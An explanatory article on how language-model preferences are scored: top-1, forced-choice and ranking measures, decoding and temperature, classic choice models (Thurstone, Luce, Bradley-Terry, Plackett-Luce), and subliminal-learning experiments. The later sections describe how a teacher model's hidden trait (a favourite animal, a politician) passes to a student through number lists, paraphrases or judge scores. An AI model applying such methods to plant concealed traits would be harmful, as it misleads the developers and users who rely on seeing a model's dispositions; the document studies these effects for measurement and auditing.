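# Measuring what a model prefers: top-1, forced-choice and ranking scores

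## What is being measured when we ask what a model prefers?

Measuring a language model's preferences means giving it choices, recording what it picks and turning the record into a number. The choices may concern tasks, moral values, baby names or animals, and the number may be a percentage, a rank or a chess-style rating. Researchers use these numbers to audit chat systems and to find habits left by training. Developers use them to choose the models that grade other models, and a few people want them because they suspect that a model's preferences could matter morally.

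A preference here means only a behavioural tendency to favour one option over another that persists across wordings, orders and occasions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use a similar notion, a stable disposition to choose, because it lets them set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more cautious, claiming only that a model behaves as if orderings of the items generated its choices, without implying anything about the mechanism.

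By this definition, a single answer cannot establish a preference. If a chat model answers "owl" once, we learn only that "owl" was one of the answers it could give.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with only four possible next tokens. Raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

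Someone has to pick a rule for choosing a token from those four percentages. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is proportional to its token's probability. Either way, the system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

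The decoding rule affects how often each answer appears. In the toy case, greedy decoding produces the leading token every time, while sampling produces it 64 times in 100. Another setting, the temperature, divides the raw scores before softmax, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The leading token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at 2.0, although the model is unchanged. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) examines choices of travel destination and finds that the spread of answers grew with temperature in all six settings it tested. Some variation remained even under greedy decoding because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Aboulalaâ points out that plain sampling, at a temperature of 1 and with no trimming of unlikely tokens, is the only rule that draws exactly from the model's own distribution. This makes it the natural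 choice for studying that distribution, though a greedy score may better describe a product that uses greedy decoding.

Researchers can also measure a preference without sampling answers, by reading the probability the model assigns to each one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-probability. A probability of 0.2 becomes about −1.6, and lower probabilities are further below zero. Researchers can read the log-probability even of a text the model never writes. If a model gives "shrew" a chance of one in 100,000, then 5,000 sampled answers will most likely contain no shrew, but its log-probability can still be compared before and after training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026)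 uses this method. It gives the model beginnings such as "My favorite animal is the", reads the exact probability of each animal as the next word, and averages over 50 such beginnings.

### One animal, three questions

The simplest way to ask is with an open question, such as "In one word, what is your favourite animal?" The researcher chooses a reference item in advance, such as the owl, and asks the question many times. The top-1 score is the share of first answers that name the owl.

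van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, show what this looks like in practice. Subliminal learning is an effect in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output, often mere lists of numbers, although the output never mentions the trait. To see whether a liking for some animal had crossed over, they put 50 wordings of the question to each model, drew 100 answers per wording at a temperature of 1.0, and reported how many of the 5,000 answers contained the target animal.

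A top-1 score records only whether each answer names the target. A model that answers "owl" a fifth of the time and "dolphin" otherwise gets the same score for the owl as one that answers "owl" a fifth of the time and spreads the rest over forty animals. Refusals and garbled replies also count as misses, and there can be many of them. When van der Weijden and colleagues had a separate model sort the replies, about 99% of the animal answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were valid. After training on the trait-bearing data, only about half were. When asked about politicians, the original Qwen refused 20 to 25% of the time, so a low score for a politician could mean that the model has little preference for that politician or that it often refuses to answer.

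A forced-choice question, such as "Owl or dolphin?", requires the model to pick one of the options offered, without abstaining. The forced-choice score for owls is how often the model picks the owl. There are usually two options, but *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses five animals, adding a phoenix and a penguin as distractors to three targets, so that a high score requires a clearer preference. Many models favor an option because of its place or its letter (position bias), so careful researchers show every pair in both orders and average the results. This is called counterbalancing.

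A forced choice between owls and dolphins records which one the model picks, but not whether it would have mentioned either animal unprompted. Owls and dolphins might together make up one free answer in a thousand, and one would still win, possibly by a wide margin. Preventing the model from avoiding the choice may also change its answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from earlier work that forced formats systematically change what models answer, in a direction that is still disputed. However, one of the studies it cites found answers fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open questions.

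Log-probabilities allow the two-way comparison to be made without the model choosing an answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) subtract the log-probability of one animal's name from that of another and call the difference the preference margin. They trained small models on scores from a judge that had a favourite animal, then compared each with a twin whose judge had a different favourite. By their criterion, the margin moved towards the judge's animal in 18 of 48 experimental conditions. They also checked sampled answers in twelve conditions and found that the animal named shifted in two, which is weak evidence after allowing for twelve tests. The margin can move without a noticeable change in a handful of answers because a typical effect, 0.035 on their scale, changes the ratio between the two names' probabilities by only about 7%.

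The third approach is to ask the model to rank a set of options, such as twenty animals, from most to least favoured. A ranking score is any number computed from that ranking, such as the owl's position or the agreement between this month's ranking and last month's. The model can write out the ranking itself, but more often the researcher builds it from pairwise choices. Twenty animals make 190 pairs, or 380 prompts if each pair is shown in both orders. The researcher can also sort the options by log-probability. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats 55 animals as candidate answers to 50 one-word questions, so every animal on the list, and no other, receives a value.

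A full ranking contains far more information than a forced choice or a top-1 answer. A choice between two animals gives at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A top-1 answer from a field of twenty gives at most a little over four bits, and a full ranking of twenty gives at most about 61. But a ranking doesn't show how much more the model prefers one animal to the next. The first two may be nearly tied and the third far behind, and the ranking would look the same as if the gaps were equal. First place also doesn't imply a strong preference if the researcher chose twenty animals that the model seldom names.

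### Two meanings of "top-1", and the trouble with "accuracy"

Benchmark designers use "top-1" differently, to mean the share of questions on which the model gives the reference answer the highest score of all the options. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) scores multiple-choice tests this way. It treats the option with the highest probability as the one the model "selected", so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

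The two counts can differ greatly. Suppose that under each of 50 wordings, a model gives "dog" a probability of 35%, "owl" 30%, and every other animal less. About 30% of sampled answers will name the owl, but it won't be the highest-scoring option under any of the wordings. If the owl's probability rises to 36% and only the rarer animals' probabilities fall, the owl's share of sampled answers will rise to about 36%, while the share of wordings under which it scores highest will go from zero to 100%. Readers should check which count a "top-1 score" reports before comparing it with other scores.

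Which option is "highest-scoring" also depends on what is scored. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one can score an option's letter or its full text, and that the letter is far simpler. The two scores may disagree with each other or with the answer the model writes. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier work in which the option with the most probable first token frequently differed from the written answer, more so for models that follow instructions poorly. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested judgements about sentences, which, unlike preferences, have right answers. Larger models from Google's Gemma 4 family did much better when they chose between two sentences than when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities.

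The second count can be called top-1 accuracy when questions have right answers, but not when they ask for something like a favourite animal, where no answer is correct. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of choice among numbers, baby names and invented cities. Five models were each shown 200 pairs from each domain, in both orders and under 50 wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per domain for each model. When choosing between two numbers, the models picked the larger one 70 to 79% of the time. That is a fairly strong regularity, though it would be absurd to call it "70% accuracy".

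We can speak of a preference test's accuracy, as we do of a blood test's, when we ask whether it detects a preference that a researcher has deliberately trained into a model. If the model was trained to favour owls, then "the model favours owls" is true, and the test can be right or wrong about it. A model's probabilities don't identify the right answer, since, as Aboulalaâ puts it, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

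### Who has preferences in this sense, and why people measure them

Preferences can be measured in reward models and AI judges as well as in chat models. A reward model is trained to score answers, and developers use its scores to train another model or select its output. It typically returns a number and no text, so it can't answer an open question. But it can score "owl", "dolphin" and eighteen other answers to the animal question. The highest score gives a top-1 result, comparing any two gives a forced choice, and sorting all twenty gives a ranking. An AI judge is a language model that also grades answers, sometimes by writing a verdict. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the judge writes nothing, and its score is the log-probability it assigns to the other model's text.

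People who audit values want to know which considerations a model puts first. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares 16 values in pairs by asking the model which is more important to uphold. The answers give its stated preferences, meaning what it says it favours in the abstract. The paper then presents about 3,000 concrete dilemmas and credits a win to the values behind each action the model chooses. These choices give its revealed preferences, meaning what it chooses in a situation. The auditor ranks the values from 1 to 16 on each measure and compares the rankings. Wang and colleagues think a hypothetical dilemma is too weak a test for its results to be called "revealed". In their own experiments, on 20 models, each model had to start on the task it had picked.

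Detecting traits left by training is different because it requires measuring a change. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on neutral data, and in about 78% after training on number or chess sequences from a model that had been told to love him. Kim and Choi tested whether judges can also pass on traits. They told a judge to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but had it score only strings of syllables or numbers. In four of twelve conditions, the judge's preference still appeared in the trained model's own answers.

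Model welfare is the most speculative reason to measure preferences. If some AI systems have interests that deserve weight, a record of what they choose would be one place to begin. Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with its Claude models, already report task preferences, although Wang and colleagues complain that these cover only five dimensions, such as difficulty and urgency, in a single model family. They also argue, more practically, that a model may avoid tasks it disfavours or do them less well.

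Choosing a reward model is the most routine and best-funded use of preference measurements. The developer wants the candidate whose preferences will produce a good model after training. Whether a high score on a set of pairs predicts that has to be tested separately.

### Tendency, role or wording

Suppose a model picks the owl over the dolphin 80% of the time. That may reflect a stable tendency, a role the model is playing, or the wording of the test, and we can't tell which from that figure alone.

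The first reading has some support. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, draw on a philosophical view that attributes beliefs to a system based on stable patterns in its behaviour, whatever it is made of. They fitted a simple statistical model to LLMs' choices between invented drugs, policies and software, and it predicted about 80% of new choices. Purely random choices could not be predicted this well. The stable pattern need not be a single preference ordering, though, since Chawla and colleagues argue that several internally consistent orderings often fit a model's choices better.

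It is easy to give a model a role. In subliminal-learning experiments the researcher often creates the owl-lover with a few sentences of instruction, and a chat model without such instructions may still be playing the helpful character its developers trained it to play. But a bias that seems to come from a role may have another source. Kim and Choi found that judges told "You love elephants" favoured numbers of a certain size, and that for most animals the bias largely remained when the researchers replaced "love" with "hate". The bias came mainly from having the animal's name in the instructions.

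*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages. Changes in wording moved the choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average and flipped between two and six of each model's 18 choices.

Under the working definition, a result that disappears when we translate the question or reorder the options is not a preference, however large the percentage. But the definition does not separate a tendency from a role the model never drops, because both persist. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, since users meet the same behaviour in either case. It may be all that matters to someone interested in welfare, and none of the three scores can be used to detect it.

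## How can one preference give different scores?

A model whose preference stays the same can score 100% on one test and 3% on another, because the score also depends on how many alternatives the test offers and how an answer is chosen from the model's probabilities.

Choice models separate these influences. A choice model assigns each option an unobserved number, its latent strength, and uses a rule to turn strengths into choice probabilities. From the strengths and the rule, we can calculate the scores that a top-1 test, a forced choice and a ranking should each give. If two tests give different scores, we can check whether the same strengths would produce both or whether the preference changed.

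### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

One of the oldest rules comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two handwriting samples several times don't always pick the same one. He inferred that a sample's apparent quality fluctuates around a typical value. Judges pick whichever sample seems better at that moment, so they sometimes pick the slightly worse one.

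In modern notation, option *i* has an average utility *u*ᵢ, to which each occasion adds some random noise. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that *i* beats *j* is then

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / *s*), where *s* = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2*r*σᵢσⱼ).

Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The σs measure how noisy each option is, *r* is the correlation between the two noises, and *s* is the noise of the difference. Two options with equal averages each win half the time. If the averages differ by *s*, the option with the higher average wins 84% of the time. The percentages depend only on the ratio of the difference in averages to *s*, so doubling both doesn't change them.

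Thurstone attributed the correlation to the judge's mood. A judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, and the shared error cancels when he compares them. Contrast has the opposite effect. A sample looks worse next to an unusually fine one than it would alone, which exaggerates the distance between them.

If every pair has its own correlation, there are more unknowns than observed percentages. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, all options are equally noisy and the correlation is zero. An option that wins 75% of its comparisons with a rival is then 0.95 standard deviations of a single option's noise above that rival. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling.

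The law applies even when there is no right answer. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, a companion article, treats the percentages as merely proportions of similar judgments, since nothing outside the judge makes one of them correct. The law therefore suits a question about favourite animals as well as one about handwriting.

### Luce's shares

R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, proposed a different rule in 1959. He gave each option a positive strength *v* and made its chance of being the choice equal to its share of the total:

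P(*i* from a set) = *v*ᵢ / (the sum of *v* over every option in the set).

As the statistician Rodríguez explains, Luce derived this formula from a single requirement, called independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. Under this requirement, a model that names the owl three times as often as the dolphin when choosing from fifty animals must also pick the owl three times as often when choosing between those two. Once the odds between every two options are fixed, no other formula gives probabilities that match them and add up to one.

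With only two options in the set, Luce's rule becomes

P(*i* over *j*) = *v*ᵢ / (*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ),

which is the Bradley-Terry model. The special case is older than the general rule, since the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. In fact, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes, Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for chess players. Bradley came to it through food tasting, where people judge more easily if they taste only a few samples at a time.

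In one of Bradley's examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, and the fitted strengths, scaled to add up to one, were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still predicts that the third should win about 62% of the time, because 0.23 is 62% of the two strengths combined. For the pairs that the tasters did compare, the predictions were close enough to the results that Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model.

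*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains how the two rules are connected. If we keep Thurstone's fluctuating utilities but replace the bell curve with a lopsided curve, the double exponential distribution, we get exactly Luce's rule, with *v* equal to exp(*u*). For pairs, the two rules make almost the same predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Luce's rule predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 91%.

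Economists use Luce's rule too. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* notes that the rule is equivalent, after a suitable transformation, to the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice data. Softmax has the same form, with *v* = exp(*z*), where *z* is a token's raw score. So a model that samples its next token at a temperature of 1 follows Luce's rule by construction.

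That guarantee covers only a single prompt. "What is your favourite animal?" and "Owl or dolphin?" are different prompts, so the model computes new scores for each. The odds between owl and dolphin may differ between the two questions, and we can only find out by testing.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

Luce's rule extends to rankings if we treat a ranking as a series of choices. The model picks its favourite from the full list, then from whatever is left, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the probability of the whole ranking. This is the Plackett-Luce model, named partly after Plackett, who applied his methods to election data in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975).

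Suppose the owl has a strength of 3, the dolphin 2 and the cat 1. The owl comes first with probability 3/6, and the dolphin then beats the cat with probability 2/3, so the ranking owl, dolphin, cat has a probability of 1/3. This is the most likely of the six possible rankings, but the model will produce a different one two times out of three. The probabilities of the three rankings that place the owl above the dolphin add up to 60%, the same as Bradley-Terry gives for the pair.

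Twenty animals have more than two billion billion possible rankings, and the Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to each of them using only nineteen free numbers (the twentieth follows once we fix the scale). To do this, it makes the strong assumption that which animal comes first has no bearing on the order of the rest. Voters often violate this assumption, because those who rank one candidate first tend to rank that candidate's allies high as well.

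### One option among 2, 4, 10 and 100

To work out how far apart the scores of a single preference can be, we assume Luce's rule, with strengths that stay the same from one question to the next. One option is three times as strong as each of its rivals. When a question offers *n* options, including this one, a sampled answer names it with probability 3/(3 + *n* − 1).

| Number of options | Sampled answers that name it | Greedy answers that name it | Average place in a sampled ranking |
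|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 25% | 100% | 3.25 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 100% | 25.75 |

The preference is the same in every row. The sampled share falls because each added rival takes up part of the total. Greedy decoding picks the preferred option every time because it is always the strongest. In the rankings, each rival has a one-in-four chance of landing above the preferred option, so that option ends up about a quarter of the way down a long list.

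The 2.9% score reflects a preference, since an option with no advantage would get 1%. Even a weak preference can score 100% under greedy decoding, which would pick an option every time if it were only 1% stronger than its rivals. Sampling would pick that same option in 50.2% of two-way choices.

Temperature changes how often a preferred option is chosen. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature raises every strength to the power of one over the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a threefold advantage becomes ninefold, so the option wins 90% of two-way choices and 8.3% of choices among a hundred. As the temperature approaches zero, the advantage grows without limit and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

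### A large change behind an unchanged answer

The second example also assumes Luce's rule, and compares one model before and after training. Before training, the model answers an open question about animals with "dog" 60% of the time, "newt" 1% and "shrew" 0.1%. Training raises "shrew" to 5% and leaves "dog" and "newt" unchanged, so the combined share of the other animals falls by 4.9 percentage points.

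The greedy answer is "dog" both before and after training, so greedy decoding doesn't show that the shrew has become fifty times as likely. The sampled top-1 score for the shrew rises from 0.1% to 5%, a change we would probably notice in a hundred answers and certainly in a thousand.

In a forced choice against the newt, training raises the shrew's share from 9% (0.1/1.1) to 83% (5/6). Against the dog, the same training raises it from 0.2% to only 7.7%. The size of a forced-choice effect therefore depends heavily on the opponent, and the test is most sensitive when the opponent is close in strength.

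Free answers can also change while a forced choice stays the same. Suppose training raises the shrew from 0.5% to 5% of free answers and the newt from 0.1% to 1%. The shrew now comes up ten times as often, but its share against the newt is 83% both before and after, because their ratio is unchanged. A researcher who ran only that forced choice would conclude that training had no effect.

### Correcting for chance

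Since a random guesser gets 50% with two options and 33% with three, researchers often correct for chance before they compare such results. The usual formula is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The formula gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) uses it to study whether models can recognise the output of models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. The researchers trained models to pick out the text produced at a given precision from two or three texts. Accuracy rose to about 61% with two texts and about 60% with three. The formula turns these accuracies into 0.22 and 0.40, because guessing is right half the time with two texts and a third of the time with three.

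We derive the formula by assuming that the model always answers a fraction *k* of the questions correctly and picks uniformly at random on the rest. With *n* options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. This assumption is reasonable for an exam candidate who has either learned a fact or not.

A noisy preference doesn't divide into knowing and guessing in this way. If we correct the shares in the table above, the option with a threefold advantage scores 0.50 with two options, 0.33 with four, 0.17 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. Under Luce's rule, an option *v* times as strong as each rival has a corrected score of (*v* − 1)/(*v* + *n* − 1) in a list of *n* options. The correction puts guessing at zero on every test, but the same preference still scores lower as the list gets longer.

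### Converting to a common strength

To compare tests with different numbers of options, it is better to calculate the latent strength from each share. If Luce's rule holds and the rivals are equally strong, an option that wins a share *p* of choices among *n* options is (*n* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*) times as strong as each rival. A share of 25% from ten options gives 9 × 0.25/0.75, which is 3. The other sampled shares in the table also give 3.

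In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) do the same with Thurstone's bell curves. Ten models answered the same questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. The researchers assume that each answer receives a noisy score, averaging zero for other models' answers and *X* for the model's own, and that the model picks the highest. Accuracy rises steadily with *X*, so each accuracy corresponds to exactly one *X*, which they use to calculate the expected accuracy with two options. For example, 60% from three options corresponds to about 73% from two, compared with 75% under Luce's rule. Two-option accuracy is a convenient common scale partly because it equals the AUC of the underlying scores, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

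For many of the models, the converted accuracies from two, three and five options were close together, as they should be if a single strength explains all three. But after conversion, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better with three and five options than with two, while GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B did worse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the length of the answers and the number of options caused these differences, because both affected position bias. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for instance, had no position bias with two options but strongly preferred the last option with three or five.

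Such mismatches could also arise because the conversion assumes that all the other answers are equally attractive, which the paper's results contradict. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models were choosing the answer they rated best, whoever had written it.

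Converting a top-1 score to a pairwise score can be inaccurate when the rivals differ in strength. If an answer has strength 1 and its two rivals have strengths 3 and 1/3, it wins 25% of the time against the stronger rival and 75% against the weaker one, for an average of 50%. Under Luce's rule, it is chosen from all three 23% of the time. Converting that to a pairwise score by assuming equally strong rivals gives 37.5%, which is 12.5 points too low. When rivals differ a lot, estimating a strength for each of them is safer.

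The choice of noise also matters, especially for long lists. Suppose an option wins 75% of its pairs. With ten options, Thurstone's Case V predicts that it will win about 33% of the time, while Luce's rule predicts 25%. With a hundred options, the predictions are about 8% and 2.9%. Case V's normal noise has a thinner upper tail than the noise implied by Luce's rule, so weak rivals are less likely to get a draw high enough to win.

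More choices between pairs would hardly help to decide between these predictions. Yellott proves that several kinds of independent noise reproduce Luce's rule exactly in choices between two options, but only double exponential noise does so once choices among three are included. A researcher who wants to predict free answers from forced choices should therefore also test some longer lists.

### What each score can identify

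A greedy answer identifies the leader. It carries no information about the distance to second place, or about the order of the rest.

A sampled top-1 score gives one item's share of choices from the whole field. Under Luce's rule, a share of 20% means the item's rivals are together four times as strong as it is, but it doesn't show how strong each rival is. If the researcher keeps the full tally of answers, the ratio of any two items' counts estimates the ratio of their strengths. The estimate will be very rough for an item that comes up twice in 5,000 answers.

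One forced choice made by greedy decoding shows which of the two options is stronger. If the model samples its answer many times, the share of wins also shows how far apart the options are. A 75% share, for example, means odds of three to one. Bradley notes that we can place all the items on one scale without testing every pair, as long as the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items.

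A single ranking shows only the order of the items. If a model produces many rankings that vary, Plackett-Luce can use how often neighbouring items swap places to estimate how far apart the items' scores are.

None of these scores has a natural zero. Multiplying all of Luce's strengths by ten doesn't change the predicted choices, and neither does adding a constant to all of Thurstone's utilities. A model that "likes" all twenty animals on a list could give the same answers as one that "dislikes" them all.

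We also can't separate the strength of a preference from the amount of noise in a model's answers. If one model picks the owl over the dolphin 90% of the time and another does so 75% of the time, the first may favour owls more, or it may answer more consistently.

Two methods of asking can give different scores for the same preference if they differ in their noise. Economists have long found that people choose a safe lottery over a risky one more often than they put a higher value on it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't imply, as some concluded, that people have no stable preferences about risk. In the paper's model, a person with a stable preference will favour the same lottery more than half the time by either method, but the two percentages can differ.

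A group's choices and stated values can even favor different options on average without anyone's preference changing. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the safe lottery, and their answers reflect this 95% of the time when they choose but only 55% of the time when they state values. The other 40 prefer the risky lottery, and their answers reflect this 95% of the time with either method. The safe lottery then wins 59% of choices but only 35% of valuations.

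O'Donoghue and colleagues reexamined 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. However, this test was not very sensitive. In newer data, they could match each person's choices with that person's valuations. After adding assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of results. The deviations had no consistent direction. These findings are a reason to compare two scores of a language model prompt by prompt instead of comparing their averages.

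### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's rule assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fails when some options resemble each other. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in 1960 with a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, though textbooks usually use an example with buses.

Half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, nearly all of its riders will switch to the red bus, because the buses differ only in colour, and about half of the commuters will still take the train. Luce's rule instead predicts that two thirds will take the train, because it keeps the odds of train to red bus at two to one.

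Yellott uses a similar example with drinks, which shows when duplicates are harmless. If a tray holds one coffee, one tea and one milk, and we replace each with five identical copies, the chance that someone takes a coffee should stay the same, and under Luce's rule it does. But if the three drinks are equally popular and we add only a second cup of coffee, coffee's share rises from a third to a half under Luce's rule, although nobody likes coffee any more than before.

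The same can happen in a list of animals. Suppose a model picks "owl" 40% of the time from a short list, and we then add "barn owl" and "snowy owl". If the model treats all three as versions of one answer, most of the times it picks a new one, it would otherwise have picked "owl". The top-1 score for "owl" may then fall below the score for "dog", even though the model favours owls over dogs as much as before.

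Thurstone's full law can handle such cases because it allows the noise of similar options to be correlated. If whatever makes a commuter favour the red bus today also makes him favour the blue one, adding a second bus hardly raises the chance that he will choose a bus over the train. The correlation has to be between particular options, because Yellott shows that in Case V a correlation shared equally by all options has no effect on any choice.

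Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, built a practical method on correlated noise of this kind. They considered the independence property quite unrealistic in many situations, and thought the logit, which has this property, was popular because it was easy to compute. Their method is more realistic but requires estimating more quantities, and only choices among three or more options can show that two of them are close substitutes.

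Luce's rule can also fail when we pool people with different tastes. In the bus example, half the commuters might strongly prefer trains and the other half strongly prefer buses of any colour. Each commuter could then obey the rule individually, even though their pooled choices break it. Bradley describes a tasting of roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in only one of ten comparisons, and the other preferred it in seven of ten. Their combined results showed no significant difference between the diets because their opposite tastes largely cancelled out.

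A model's preferences can change with the wording of the question. If half the wordings lead a model to answer "dog" and the other half lead it to answer "owl" or "eagle" equally often, the pooled shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Removing the eagle from the list leaves the dog at 50%, but Luce's rule would predict 67%. A mixture like this would also explain why Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often fit a model's choices better than one. Fitting the answers to each wording separately before averaging would show whether this is the cause.

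## What does the first answer reveal, and what does it hide?

Researchers use top-1 scores most heavily to detect subliminal learning, the passing of a trait from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) through unrelated data. They choose the teacher's favourite animal, so they know which answer the student would give if it picked up the preference. The experiments are therefore a good test of what counting first answers can detect and what it misses.

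### Fifty questions, many answers

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the test in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the lists, without the system prompt. Then they asked the copy 50 questions about its favourite animal.

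Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, reuse the 50 questions and draw 200 answers to each at a temperature of 1.0, or 10,000 answers per model. For each question, they calculate the share of answers that contain the target's name, then average the 50 shares. To compare two students, they subtract one's share from the other's on each question and test whether the differences average zero. This cancels the effect of a question's wording, since asking which animal "speaks to your soul" may lead any model to name wolves.

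We count answers with a plain string match, so "Owls!" and "the barn owl" both count, which is usually what we want. But "I can't choose, though many people love owls" would also count.

According to Gisler and colleagues, Cloud's students named the owl 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. In their own experiment, the teacher's output looked more like ordinary text. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and a second model removed paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The same comparison showed gains of 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point gain for owls could have been chance.

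The elephant's 2.6-point gain is statistically significant and the owl's 3.6-point gain isn't, because the owl's gain varied much more from question to question. Working back from the published p-values gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the owl and 0.8 for the elephant. If a model names the owl about a tenth of the time, sampling noise from drawing only 200 answers per question contributes about 0.4 points to the owl's standard error. So more question wordings would have reduced that error, while more answers to the same questions would hardly have helped.

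In a second experiment, the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Their students still named that animal more often than students of a neutral teacher who had paraphrased the same insults, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 points for eagles. The top-1 score evidently reflects something other than the literal content of the training text.

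Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment on small open models, and their results were more uneven. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Google's Gemma 3, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In Qwen, the effect reversed for three of the ten animals. Students whose teacher had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did.

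They report their results as log-odds ratios instead of percentage points. The odds of an answer are its share divided by the share of everything else. Qwen's jump from 0.06% to 78% for Donald Trump is a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. A rise from 0.06% to 1% gives 2.8, while a rise from 30% to 50% gives only 0.85, even though the first is a gain of about 1 percentage point and the second a gain of 20. Percentage points measure the change a user would notice, while log-odds are closer to the latent strengths of the choice models and make changes in rare answers look large.

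### One student, 98% and 1%

All 50 questions normally run under the same system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies that prompt. Qwen's default tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The paper also tests an empty prompt and one that tells the model it is ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. The table gives the share of answers that name the wolf, for three students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The untrained model's share was 8.9%.

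| Prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the bottom row names the wolf almost every time or almost never, depending on two names in the system prompt, even though its weights are the same in both tests. A tendency this dependent on one cue hardly counts as a preference under the working definition. Testing 50 wordings of the question would not have revealed this dependence, because they vary only the question.

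In the last column, the ChatGPT prompt itself probably accounts for most of the rise over the baseline. A student trained under the Qwen prompt and tested under the ChatGPT prompt names the wolf 18.8% of the time, twice the baseline, and the student trained under the empty prompt scores about the same.

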